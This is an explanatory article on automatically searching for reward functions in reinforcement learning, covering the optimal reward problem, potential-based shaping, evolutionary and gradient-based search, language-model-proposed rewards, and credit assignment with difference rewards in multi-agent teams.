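# Automatically searched reward functions for single and multiple agents, compared with hand-designed ones

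## What is a reward function, and what does it mean to search for one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. Usually a person writes the rule, trains an agent on it, looks at what the agent does, then revises the rule and tries again.

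The alternative to designing a reward function by hand is to optimise it too. A search procedure proposes candidate reward functions, trains agents on each, and keeps the candidates whose agents behave best. The designer needs a separate measure of how good the learned behaviour is, because the candidates reward different things on different scales and their rewards can't be compared directly. This measure is usually called fitness, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

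### One agent in a grid, then several

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) uses a task in which an agent starts in the top-left corner of a square grid and has to reach the bottom-right corner. The agent's position is the state, and an action is a move to a neighbouring square. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) formally defines a policy as a function that assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. An episode is one attempt at the task, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 250 steps.

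The agent tries to maximise the return, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

The agent here uses Q-learning to find such a policy. It keeps a table with a Q-value for each pair of state and action, which is its current estimate of the return from taking that action in that state. After each move, it shifts the Q-value for that move a little towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the new state. It moves at random in 5% of steps to keep exploring, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. A training run starts with a fresh table and ends when the step budget runs out. Because of the random moves, two runs with different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices) can end quite differently.

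Müller and Kudenko use two reward functions for this task. The first gives 1 for entering the goal and 0 for everything else, and the second gives −1 for every step. On a 25-by-25 grid, the shortest route takes 48 moves. With γ = 0.95, its return is about 0.090 under the first function and −18.3 under the second. For a 60-move route, the returns are about 0.049 and −19.1. The shorter route has the higher return under both functions, and both have the same optimal policy.

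The two reward functions are not equally easy to learn from. The first is sparse, meaning the agent receives zero reward until it happens to reach the goal. Under the second, every action the agent tries soon looks worse than the ones it has not tried, so it explores more systematically. Two reward functions can therefore have the same optimal behavior but differ in how soon the agent learns it, or whether it learns it within the training budget.

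With several agents on the grid, each has its own observations and policy, but what happens next depends on all their actions. *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2014) studies teams of two agents that share one measure of success but cannot communicate. Each agent is part of the other's environment, so that environment keeps changing as the agent learns. The conventional choice is to train every agent on the shared team reward, but a search can give each agent a different one.

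### Evaluation and guidance

Liu and colleagues distinguish two roles that a reward function plays. It evaluates, because the expected total of reward puts policies in order from worse to better. It also guides, because the agent's estimates of future reward determine what it actually does while it learns. When a designer writes a single reward function, that function has to serve in both roles at once. Reward search splits them: fitness does the evaluating, and the reward function is free to be whatever guides best. (The literature has several vocabularies for this split. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, for instance, call the reward that defines the task "extrinsic" and the reward that helps the agent learn "intrinsic".)

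Reward search starts with a fitness measure and looks for a reward function that better guides learning towards it. Inverse reinforcement learning and preference elicitation address a different problem, in which nobody has written the goal down. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations, while preference elicitation infers one from a person's answers to queries.

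Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the search in words, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wrote it as a formula the year after. With slightly changed letters, the optimal reward problem is to find

R* = arg max over R ∈ 𝓡 of 𝔼[ f(h) ], where M ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(R), M⟩

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out.

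- h is a history: everything the agent observed and did over its whole lifetime, from the first clumsy step to the last.
- f(h) is the fitness of that history, a single number.
- A(R) is the agent A learning from the reward function R. "The agent" here covers its learning algorithm, its memory and its parameter settings.
- M is an environment, which the designer draws from a distribution P of environments in which the agent should do well.
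- ⟨A(R), M⟩ is the interaction of the two. Chance plays a part in it, so the same R and M can produce many different histories.
- 𝔼 is the average over the draws of M and h.
- 𝓡 is the set of candidate reward functions, and arg max picks out the member of 𝓡 with the highest average.

The fitness function f does not include R, so a reward function can raise fitness only through the behaviour it produces in a particular agent. The best reward function, R*, therefore depends on the agent as well as the task, and may change if the learning algorithm changes. Because f measures fitness over the agent's whole lifetime, a reward function that produces decent behaviour early can beat one that produces perfect behaviour late. Zheng and colleagues point out that a designer could choose to score only the final episode instead. Another option is to count the effort of learning as a second objective.

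The search takes a lot of computation because scoring a single R in the formula requires training agents on it from scratch, usually many times. This training is the inner loop, and the outer loop uses the scores to choose which candidates to try next.

If 𝓡 includes the reward function that gives the agent its fitness as it goes along, then R* by definition cannot do worse than that function. This guarantee is weak because it doesn't establish how large the gain is. Liu and colleagues add that even if a better reward function exists, it may be hard or impossible to find.

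### Why the best guide may not be the fitness measure

An agent with limits can score higher on fitness by learning from a reward other than fitness. In the 2010 article, Singh and colleagues concede that an agent could learn the fitness-maximising policy with fitness itself as the reward if it had a long enough life, an unchanging environment, and an algorithm and state representation that guarantee convergence. Real agents lack at least one of these.

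The 2009 paper makes this point with an experiment called the hungry-thirsty task. The agent moves around a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms, with gaps to pass through. Food is in one corner and water in another. Their locations vary at random between environments but stay fixed during an agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. The agent's state includes two on-off flags, "hungry" and "thirsty". Eating turns hunger off for one step. Drinking turns thirst off, and thirst then returns with probability 0.1 at each step, which takes about ten steps on average. Attempts to eat fail while the agent is thirsty.

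Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness directly.

The agent used Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and a table of 864 entries (36 squares × 4 flag combinations × 6 actions). The candidate reward functions ignored the agent's position and depended only on the two flags, so each candidate was a set of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues exhaustively tested 3,240 of them. For each one, they tried a coarse range of learning rates and exploration rates and kept the best result, so that no candidate would score badly merely because of a poorly chosen setting.

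They compared the best candidate overall with reward functions built only from fitness, that is, ones that pay one amount when the agent is not hungry and another amount otherwise. Many of the 3,240 candidates beat the best of these throughout the agent's lifetime. The winner was this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent spends nearly all its time hungry, so the top row matters most. In that row, the reward function penalizes thirst by an extra 0.04 per step. Every candidate that beat the best fitness-based reward penalized thirst, but fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell quickly on both sides. Some candidates kept agents free of thirst far more of the time but scored badly because those agents drank and did not eat often enough.

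An agent with a fitness-based reward could still discover the use of water. Q-learning would eventually pass the value of food back along the path to the water corner, but this takes many visits and the agent's lifetime is finite. The thirst penalty gives immediate feedback about something that is true in every environment of the set, that water makes eating possible. The agent then has to learn only where the water is, which differs between environments.

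Part of what the search found has less to do with thirst than with what suits this learning algorithm. The simplest fitness-based reward, which gives a positive value when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very badly, and Singh and colleagues attribute this to its lack of negative values. The Q-values start near zero, so if most steps give a small negative reward, every action the agent has tried looks worse than the untried ones, and it explores, as in the −1-per-step grid above.

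The experiment is limited evidence about how searched rewards compare with hand-designed ones, because the searched reward beat only a direct translation of fitness into reward, not one designed by an expert. Someone who knew the rules of the task would probably have thought of penalising thirst, though finding the value 0.04 would have taken some trial and error. The winner was also not the best possible reward, since "optimal" always means optimal within 𝓡. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved reward functions from the same two flags without restricting them to a fixed set of values, and reported higher fitness in early results.

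The same group ran other experiments with harsher limits on the agent. In one, food appeared inside boxes, but only in the second half of a 20,000-step lifetime, so no reward function could raise fitness above zero before then. The best reward function penalized a half-open box less than a closed one, so its agents had already learned to open boxes by the time the food appeared.

In the foraging task of the 2010 article, the agent was limited by its memory. A worm lay hidden at the end of one of three corridors, and when the agent ate it, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent could see a worm only from the same square, and the model it used for planning did not include where it had already looked. Trained on fitness alone, the agent ate about 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, because it kept going back to places where it had once found food. An agent moving at random ate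 about 60. With the best reward found by the search, which put most of its weight on doing things the agent had not done recently and a small weight on eating, the agent ate about 409 on average. More training would not have helped the fitness-based agent, because the policy that got stuck was the optimal one under its faulty model.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping, an older and more cautious way to change a reward function, keeps the original reward and adds intermediate rewards so that the agent learns faster. Done carelessly, it changes the task. Suppose the designer of the grid task, which gives a reward of 1 at the goal, adds 0.2 for every move that brings the agent closer. An agent one square from the goal earns 1.2 by entering it, but about 1.95 (with γ = 0.95) by stepping away and back forever. The optimal policy is now to keep moving back and forth near the goal without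 entering it.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to rule this out, and Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives a compact account of their method. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state (for instance, higher numbers nearer the goal). For a move from state s to state s' the agent receives, on top of the ordinary reward,

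F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The shaping reward is positive when the agent moves to a state of sufficiently higher potential and negative when it moves to one of lower potential. When the discounted shaping rewards are summed over an episode of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which depends only on the first and last states. If every terminal state has zero potential, the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did in between. Shaping then adds the same amount to the return of every policy and can't change their order, so a policy that is optimal with shaping is also optimal without it.

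The potential must be zero at the end of an episode. Müller and Kudenko stress that this includes episodes cut off by a time limit, because leftover potential can favour some policies over others.

The guarantee covers only where learning ends up if it runs to completion, not how fast it gets there. Wiewiora proved that potential-based shaping has exactly the same effect on a Q-learning agent as adding Φ to its initial Q-values, given the same experiences. In tasks where an agent has to find a goal, if the initial values are too low, the time to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. A badly chosen potential can therefore make learning slower than no shaping at all.

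An agent can fail to learn efficiently even with a perfect potential. On the 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko set Φ to the true optimal value of each state, the best guidance any function of the state can provide. The agent learned quickly when all Q-values started at zero, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when they all started at −1 or all at +1. In another test, with the −1-per-step reward, they shifted the potential to suit the reward and the initial Q-values. Some runs then converged very fast, but others did not converge within 250,000 steps. The shift had added a large reward for ending an episode anywhere, so some agents kept returning to squares where the time limit had once cut them off. The optimal policy remained unchanged in all these tests.

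Potential-based rewards have a mixed record outside small grid worlds. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid robot, found that they sped up convergence only marginally. It also notes that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have used direct shaping terms, which carry no such guarantee.

A designer can restrict 𝓡 to potential-based shaping, so that every candidate preserves the optimal policy of the original reward. The search then can't find anything like the foraging reward, which helped by permanently changing the agent's objective. Niekum describes the aim of an unrestricted search as finding a new problem that is easier to solve and whose solution is close to that of the old one. The search tests this closeness only in the environments and for the training length it uses. An agent that keeps learning from R* for ten times as long is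 still maximising R*, but its behaviour may no longer have the highest fitness.

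## How does a procedure search for a reward function?

Written out step by step, the outer and inner loops of a reward search look like this:

```
repeat until the budget runs out:                  # outer loop
    propose a batch of candidate reward functions
    for each candidate R in the batch:
        for i = 1 to N:                            # inner loop
            draw an environment M and a seed
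            start a fresh agent A
            train A on R in M for a lifetime, giving history h
            score[i] = f(h)
        fitness of R = average of the N scores
    use the fitness values to decide what to propose next
return the candidate with the highest fitness
```

The inner loop is close to the procedure Singh and colleagues published in 2009. Each run starts with a fresh agent, so that what an agent learned from one candidate reward function doesn't inflate the score of a later one. The outer loop can also score candidates on more than one measure, as Grunitzki and colleagues do in their two-objective search.

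Apart from training, the outer loop does little more than sort scores and generate new candidates. The cost of a search is therefore roughly

number of candidates × seeds per candidate × cost of one training run

The hungry-thirsty search has 3,240 candidates and lifetimes of 75,000 steps, so it takes 243 million steps even with a single lifetime per candidate. With ten environments and nine combinations of learning rate and exploration rate (numbers chosen only for illustration), the total would be about 22 billion steps. Steps in a 6-by-6 grid take almost no computing time. But if one training run in a robot simulator takes two hours, 1,000 candidates with five seeds each take 10,000 hours. The runs are independent, so many computers can share them, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing time.

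Testing each candidate reward function with fewer random seeds saves compute, but if each of 1,000 candidates gets only one run, the highest-scoring one may have won by luck. The random error of an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

Another way to reduce training is to let agents keep what they have learned. Bai and colleagues, writing about the evolution of learning settings, call a search "Darwinian" if every generation of agents starts from random parameters and "Lamarckian" if agents inherit trained ones. A Lamarckian search for reward functions, though, would measure how well each function guides partly trained agents, and the best function for them may not be the best for agents that start untrained.

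### What a candidate can look like

The simplest search space is a weighted sum, R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, in which a person chooses the features x and the search chooses the weights w. Much of the human knowledge goes into the features. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Singh and Lewis searched for a reward for Acrobot, a two-link robot arm that has to swing its tip above a certain height. Their features included the height of the tip, which earlier researchers had used by itself as a reward. A designer can avoid such hints by giving every pair of observation and action its own weight. The resulting table of weights can express any reward that depends only on the current observation and action, but it is too large to be practical except in small problems.

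A symbolic program is a formula or a short piece of logic, such as "give −0.05 if the agent is thirsty and −0.01 otherwise". The designer supplies the variables and the permitted operations, and the search selects from these and combines them. The result is often readable, so a person can check what it rewards.

A neural network can take raw observations and represent rewards that nobody would think to write down. It contains little human knowledge about the form of the reward, so it has to learn that form from the training tasks, which the designer still chooses. It is also much harder to inspect than a formula.

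A reward function written as code can use any quantity the simulator makes available, such as the distance between a robot's hand and a cup, but a person had to decide to compute and name that quantity. If a language model writes the code, the candidates also draw on the human-written programs in its training data, which probably include reward functions. A search over such code may start much closer to the reward function an expert would write than a search over random weights.

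### Treating training as a black box

Exhaustive search tries every combination of a fixed set of values. With ten values per weight, four weights give 10,000 candidates, and the 13 weights of the Acrobot reward would give ten trillion. Singh and colleagues used exhaustive search because they wanted to study what good rewards look like, and it maps the whole space. This let them show that fitness falls on both sides of the best thirst penalty. Random search takes less compute and ignores earlier scores when it draws new candidates, which makes it a useful control for methods that use those scores.

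Genetic programming starts with a population of random programs, trains agents using each one as the reward function, and keeps the programs with the highest fitness as parents. It creates new programs through crossover, which swaps parts of two parents, and mutation, which changes a part at random. A common representation is a tree whose inner nodes are operations and whose leaves are variables or constants, so swapping two branches still gives a valid program. Programs tend to grow longer without getting better, a problem known as bloat, unless the designer limits their size.

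Niekum used a system of this kind, PushGP, to evolve his rewards for the hungry-thirsty task. He also ran the search with the agent's two coordinates as extra inputs. The larger search space slowed progress until about the tenth generation, but after that the search found slightly better rewards than the one with only the two flags. In another test he added two or four "distractors", inputs that were random whole numbers from 0 to 4, and progress slowed relatively little. So the designer may not need to know in advance which variables matter, at least in a task this small.

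*Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010) identified three settings where searching for a reward function might be particularly useful: sets of varying environments, environments that change over time, and tasks with short agent lifetimes. In all three, an agent has little time to learn for itself what it could get immediately from a good reward function. W. Langdon, in notes on the article for a genetic programming bibliography, describes the gain as statistically significant but apparently slight in unchanging environments, and larger for changing environments and short-lived agents.

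If a candidate is just a list of numbers, evolution strategies are a more natural choice. Bai and colleagues describe the best-known of them, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), as a repeated cycle:

1. Draw λ candidates from a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C. The mean is the current best guess, σ is the overall step size, and the matrix C sets the shape of the cloud of samples.
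2. Train agents on each candidate and score them.
3. Move m towards the μ best candidates.
4. Adjust σ and C, so that the next cloud stretches in the directions where good candidates lay.

The last step matters because reward weights often interact. In the hungry-thirsty task, for instance, the thirst penalty is the difference between two of the four rewards, so good candidates would lie along a narrow diagonal where those two rewards rise and fall together. A round cloud would put most of its samples off this diagonal, but CMA-ES would gradually stretch the cloud along it.

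Unlike genetic programming, CMA-ES can't create a new feature or change the structure of a formula. Genetic algorithms, which apply crossover and mutation to lists of numbers or symbols, can also tune weights. Bai and colleagues cite Elfwing and colleagues, who evolved the weights of a potential-based shaping reward together with the learning settings in food-capture tasks.

None of these methods requires information about how the agent learns, so they work with any learning algorithm. They also work with any fitness measure, including one that only counts wins. Their drawback is that a whole training run yields a single number, with no indication of which weight to change or in which direction.

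### Calculating which way to change the reward

A gradient gives the search a direction in which to change the reward weights. Policy-gradient methods train agents by adjusting a policy's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that raises expected return. Sorg and colleagues extended this idea to reward weights for agents that plan.

Their agent has a model T of its environment, where T(o′|o, a) is the estimated probability of observing o′ after taking action a at observation o. At every step it looks d steps ahead and scores each action:

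Q_d(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o′|o, a) max_b Q_{d−1}(o′, b), with Q₀ = R

The sum runs over all possible next observations o′. The agent then chooses an action at random, with probabilities that rise steeply with the scores. Planning is thus a formula that turns reward weights into action probabilities, and it is differentiable almost everywhere. The weights affect the agent's choices, which in turn affect how well the designer's goal is met. The algorithm computes the first effect by differentiating the planning formula and estimates the second from experience.

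After each action, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the log-probability of that action. It keeps a running sum z of these values, in which older values count for less. It then adds α × r × z to the weights, where α is a step size and r is the designer's own reward at that moment. If the agent eats a worm, this update makes its recent choices more likely.

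The search happens within a single lifetime, without restarting the agent for every candidate. The experiments took more computation than this suggests, because Sorg and colleagues tried many step sizes and fading rates for each planning depth and reported the best. Their convergence proof typically guarantees only a local optimum.

They tested the method on a foraging task with the same kind of corridors and worms as in the previous section, but at first let the agent see the worm. Food was never more than six steps away, so an agent that planned six steps ahead did as well as possible with the designer's own reward and gained nothing from a different one. Agents that planned fewer steps ahead did gain, and when the reward had a separate weight for every observation and action, they approached the best possible result at every planning depth. When the reward instead used a few features based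 on how recently the agent had visited a place or tried an action there, the search approached that result faster for agents planning three to five steps ahead, but never did for those planning fewer than three. Using only a few features sped up the search by leaving fewer rewards to try, but it excluded rewards that the agents with the shortest foresight needed.

At planning depth zero, the agent looks up the reward of each action and acts on it directly, so the reward weights are its policy and the algorithm reduces to an ordinary policy-gradient method. Sorg and colleagues proved that a flexible enough reward can make a planning agent follow any policy available at depth zero, however bad its model. In one test, they gave agents a model that left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest, but all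 the agents eventually reached the best result. With a reward this flexible, searching for a reward is much the same as searching for a policy, and the reward may contain little more than the solution to one environment.

### Gradients through the learner's own updates

Most agents learn by adjusting parameters instead of planning with a model. For them, the search has the form of a bilevel problem, an optimisation with another one inside it:

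maximise J(θ*(w)) over w, where θ*(w) = Alg(R_w)

Here w are the parameters of the reward function, Alg is the learning algorithm, θ* are the policy parameters it ends up with, and J is the expected fitness of that policy. The chain rule splits the gradient in two:

dJ/dw = dJ/dθ* · dθ*/dw

The factor dJ/dθ* is a standard policy gradient, computed with fitness as the reward. The other factor is how the learned policy would change if the reward changed slightly.

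For example, an agent goes left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and otherwise goes right. Fitness is 1 for left and 0 for right. The reward is w for left and 0 for right, and both θ and w start at 0, so p is 0.5. One policy-gradient step with learning rate 0.4 changes θ by 0.4 × p(1 − p) × w = 0.1w, so dθ/dw is 0.1. Raising θ by a small amount raises fitness by p(1 − p) = 0.25 times that amount. The derivative of fitness with respect to w is therefore 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, which is positive, so the outer loop should increase the reward for going left.

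Real training has thousands of such updates, each depending on the one before. "Unrolling" them means storing the sequence and applying the chain rule backwards through it. Memory and computation grow with every update, so researchers cut the sequence short. This can make the outer loop favour rewards that help over the next few updates rather than over the whole of training.

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) introduced an early method of this kind. Adding a learned reward improved learning in all 15 Atari games tested and in four of five simulated movement tasks with delayed rewards, compared with agents that had the same architecture and settings but no learned reward. This is evidence that the gradient is useful in large problems, but not that it replaces an expert's shaping reward. The method learned its reward for one task within one lifetime and used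 only the return of single episodes.

### Rewards learned over whole lifetimes

In 2020 Zheng and colleagues removed this last restriction. They drew a new task and a new random policy for each lifetime, and trained one reward function across many lifetimes to maximise the total task reward collected in each. They still cut the chain of updates short, but compensated by training a second network to estimate how much task reward the agent would collect in the rest of its lifetime.

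Their reward function is a recurrent neural network, one that carries a memory from step to step. Its input is the agent's whole history, including earlier episodes. The same move can therefore earn a different reward early and late in life. Zheng and colleagues tested what such rewards had captured in four grid worlds:

- In Empty Rooms, an invisible goal stayed in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward favoured unvisited squares until the agent found the goal, and after that favoured going straight back to it. Two standard hand-designed exploration bonuses kept rewarding exploration even after the agent had found the goal.
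- In Random ABC, three objects had values that varied between lifetimes. B was never worth having, while A and C were uncertain. The learned reward led the agent to try A and C in different episodes, then to return to the better one, and it penalised B throughout.
- In Key-Box, the agent had to fetch a key before it could open a box, and there were more than three billion possible states. Agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to open a box. With the learned reward, they explored almost optimally.
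- In a version of the ABC task where A and C swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before the swap. The agent's policy became more random just in time for the change.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the learned reward in one respect, because it carried over knowledge from earlier lifetimes and the baseline rewards did not. In Random ABC, the reward network also carried information about the objects from one episode to the next, which the agent could not do itself. Performance dropped badly when the researchers restricted the network's input to the current step.

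They also compared the learned reward with RL², a method that transfers a trained policy between lifetimes. RL² did better on the original tasks because its agents could move around the grid from the start. The learned reward did better when the agent changed. When the researchers swapped left with right and up with down, or added four diagonal moves, the same reward still taught new agents well. RL² did poorly with the swapped moves and could not be used with the extra ones. A reward learned with actor-critic agents, which combine a policy gradient with a learned estimate of future reward, also helped agents that used Q-learning.

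This worked because the reward depended on where the agent ended up and not on which action took it there. The generality is narrow, though, because the new agents faced the same family of small grid tasks, with object values from the same ranges. These tests show that a reward found for one learner can be useful to another, but they don't show that it is the best reward for both.

### Correcting a designer's poor hints

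A designer often has a rough idea of what helps and doesn't want the search to start from nothing. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, developed a method called BARFI for this case. The designer provides a primary reward r_p, which defines success, and an auxiliary reward r_aux, which may be a good hint or a bad one. The agent learns from a mixture:

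R_w(s, a) = w₁(s, a) + w₂(s) r_p(s, a) + w₃(s) r_aux(s, a)

The outer loop scores the resulting policy by r_p alone. It can set w₃ to zero or a negative value where the hint does harm. It also learns the discount factor and penalises high values of it, which favours rewards that let even a short-sighted agent learn good behaviour.

BARFI avoids unrolling. Suppose the inner loop has converged, so that the policy update Δ(θ*, w) is zero. If w changes slightly, θ* has to shift so that the update stays at zero. Differentiating this condition gives

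∂Δ/∂θ · dθ*/dw + ∂Δ/∂w = 0, and so dθ*/dw = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ ∂Δ/∂w

The formula depends only on where training ends, not on the path it took. It contains an inverse that is far too large to compute for a neural network, so Gupta and colleagues approximate it with a series whose computation grows linearly with the number of parameters. They also start each inner loop from the previous policy, which reduces training, but the reward is then no longer evaluated on agents trained from scratch. The derivation also assumes that the inner loop has converged.

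They compared BARFI with adding the two rewards, and with using the auxiliary reward as a shaping potential. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and scores near 500 are close to optimal. In MountainCar, a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, and the best scores are close to 1.

| | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, partly good hint |
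|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Simple sum | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Shaping potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI was never the clear winner when the hint was good, but it was the only method that did well in all four cases. Shaping gave strange results on CartPole because the hints there rewarded particular actions, while the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell covers potentials that depend only on the state. When the agent takes two good actions in a row, it receives γ times the bonus minus the bonus, which is negative. A good hint therefore discourages good actions, and a bad hint can encourage them. These results are weak evidence about shaping as its inventors meant it. Gupta and colleagues also make a more general argument against shaping, which is that a proper potential leaves the average policy-gradient update unchanged and can make individual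 updates noisier.

In a grid test, the designer's auxiliary reward gave 50 for entering the centre square, on the way to a goal that gave 100. An agent could collect extra reward by circling around the centre. BARFI learned a negative weight there, which turned the bonus into a penalty. In a harder test with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the auxiliary reward was a penalty for using force. All methods appeared to learn with the usual penalty, but when the researchers made it four times as large, only BARFI and its unrolled variant made progress.

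BARFI can correct a bad hint because it treats the primary reward as entirely correct. A mistake in the primary reward would carry over uncorrected into the result, so the designer still has to define success correctly.

### Language models as a source of candidates

A language model can propose the candidates. It receives a description of the task, and often the environment's code, and writes several reward functions as ordinary programs. The inner loop trains agents on them as before. The outer loop then gives the model the scores, sometimes with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and prompts it for improved versions. Eureka, published in 2023, is a well-known example. The procedure resembles genetic programming, except that the changes come from a model trained on human code and text instead of from random crossover and mutation. Most random edits to a program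 are useless, so better proposals could reduce the number of candidates a search needs, though each candidate still requires a full set of training runs.

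## What changes when several agents learn at the same time?

When a team of agents has a common objective, fitness measures what they achieve together, but each agent still learns from its own stream of rewards. This creates two difficulties, which a small example can show. (Agents with opposed interests raise a further question, which the next section takes up.)

Two rovers explore a planet, and each visits one site per day. Site A is worth 10 points to the team and site B is worth 6, but a second rover at the same site adds nothing. The team scores 10 if both rovers go to A, 6 if both go to B, and 16 if they split up.

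Suppose each rover receives the team score as its reward. Rover 2 tries B for the first time while rover 1 goes to A as usual, and both receive 16 instead of 10. Rover 1's learning algorithm then raises its estimate of the reward for going to A, although rover 1 did nothing new. Working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result is called the credit assignment problem. It gets harder as the team grows, because in a team of 30 each agent's reward mostly reflects what the other 29 did.

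The other difficulty is non-stationarity, meaning that each agent's surroundings change as its teammates learn. As long as rover 2 goes to A, rover 1 does best to go to B. But rover 2 may also be learning to go to B because rover 1 has been going to A. If both switch to B on the same day, the score drops to 6, and each has adapted to the other's old behaviour. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, in *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*, note that separate Q-learners can settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone, but this is not guaranteed to be the best outcome for the team.

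Both difficulties also affect the outer loop of a reward search. If each agent has its own reward function, a candidate is a set of reward functions with one fitness score. A low score may mean that rover 1's reward is bad, that rover 2's is bad, or that two sensible rewards work badly together. A score for rover 1's reward also applies only when rover 2 has the same reward as in that test. Since two runs with identical rewards can settle into different arrangements, the search may need more seeds per candidate than for a single agent.

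### One reward function for the team, or one for each agent

Searching for one shared reward function takes much less computation than searching for a separate one for each agent. In the previous section's four-weight example, giving each of three agents its own function raises the number of candidates from 10,000 to a trillion. The search could adjust one agent's reward at a time while holding the others fixed, but each change would make the earlier scores out of date.

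Separate rewards are also more likely to make learning unstable. If the rewards change during training, changing one agent's reward changes its behaviour, which changes the problem that the other agents' rewards were meant to help with. Separate rewards can also lead teammates to work against each other. A shared function avoids some of these problems and can still give agents different rewards. If its input is each agent's own observation, an agent next to a goal gets a different reward from an agent stuck behind a wall.

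The main argument for separate rewards is that they can give agents separate roles. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example that can be solved exactly. Two agents each choose an average action, and the team gets its best return, −1.5, when one chooses ½ and the other −½. Each agent learns from the team reward plus two guiding objectives, one favouring actions near +1 and the other favouring actions near −1. When both agents put the same weights on these objectives, the best return is −1.5625. Well-chosen separate weights bring the return to −1.5, but if the agents swap their weights, it falls to −1.75. A search over separate rewards therefore also has to find which reward to give each agent.

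Whether specialised roles help a team depends on how its score is calculated. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) analyses teams whose members divide their effort among several tasks. Suppose there are two tasks, each task's score is the largest effort that any single agent puts into it, and the team's score is the lower of the two. Agents that all behave alike score at most 0.5, by splitting their effort evenly, while two specialists score 1. If each task's score is instead the average effort of all agents, and they can divide their effort freely, specialists gain nothing. Specialisation also has a drawback, because agents with different policies share fewer parameters and learn less from each other's experience.

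Agents can also take on roles without separate rewards. Amir and colleagues found that teams with separate policies lost their advantage when agents were given richer observations, because agents with identical policy networks could then behave differently. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains a team of language models on one collective reward, cites an earlier finding that agents trained on the team reward alone matched methods built for credit assignment on StarCraft benchmarks. It also cites a finding that agents playing hide-and-seek developed a division of labour from a team reward.

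### Difference rewards

An expert can also address credit assignment directly, without a search. The difference reward pays agent i

D_i = G(z) − G(z without i)

where z stands for what all the agents did and the state they did it in, and G is the team's score. The second term is the score the team would have had without agent i. For the two rovers:

| | Both at A | Rover 1 at A, rover 2 at B |
|---|---|---|
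| Team score G | 10 | 16 |
| Value of the site rover 2 visits | 10 | 6 |
| Difference reward of rover 1 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 16 − 6 = 10 |
| Difference reward of rover 2 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 16 − 10 = 6 |

If rover 2's reward were the value of the site it visits, it would lose 4 by moving to B, although the move is good for the team. Its difference reward rises by 6, as much as the team score, because it is the team score minus what rover 1 would score alone, which rover 2 cannot change. As long as its teammates' actions stay fixed, an agent therefore ranks its own actions in the same order under D_i as under G. Mannion and colleagues proved this for the immediate reward in each state, with any number of agents and objectives, assuming that actions have deterministic effects.

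In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, Agogino and Tumer call a reward with this property "factored". They also want it to be "learnable", meaning that it responds strongly to the agent's own actions and weakly to everyone else's. The team reward is factored but hard to learn from in a large team. If eight more rovers worked at other sites, their successes and failures would affect the team reward but cancel out of the difference rewards of rovers 1 and 2.

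The cancellation is only partial. In the table, Rover 1's difference reward jumps from 0 to 10 although Rover 1 never moved, because its visit to A stopped being redundant. The problem also remains non-stationary. When both rovers are at A and earn 0, both have a reason to leave, and if both go to B they earn 0 again.

Even so, difference rewards have done well in experiments. Agogino and Tumer evolved neural networks to control teams of ten and thirty simulated rovers, and report that difference rewards led to performance up to 600% better than the team score did. At first, rovers with a selfish reward learned faster than those with the team score, but in the ten-rover test with fixed sites they soon stopped improving and fell behind.

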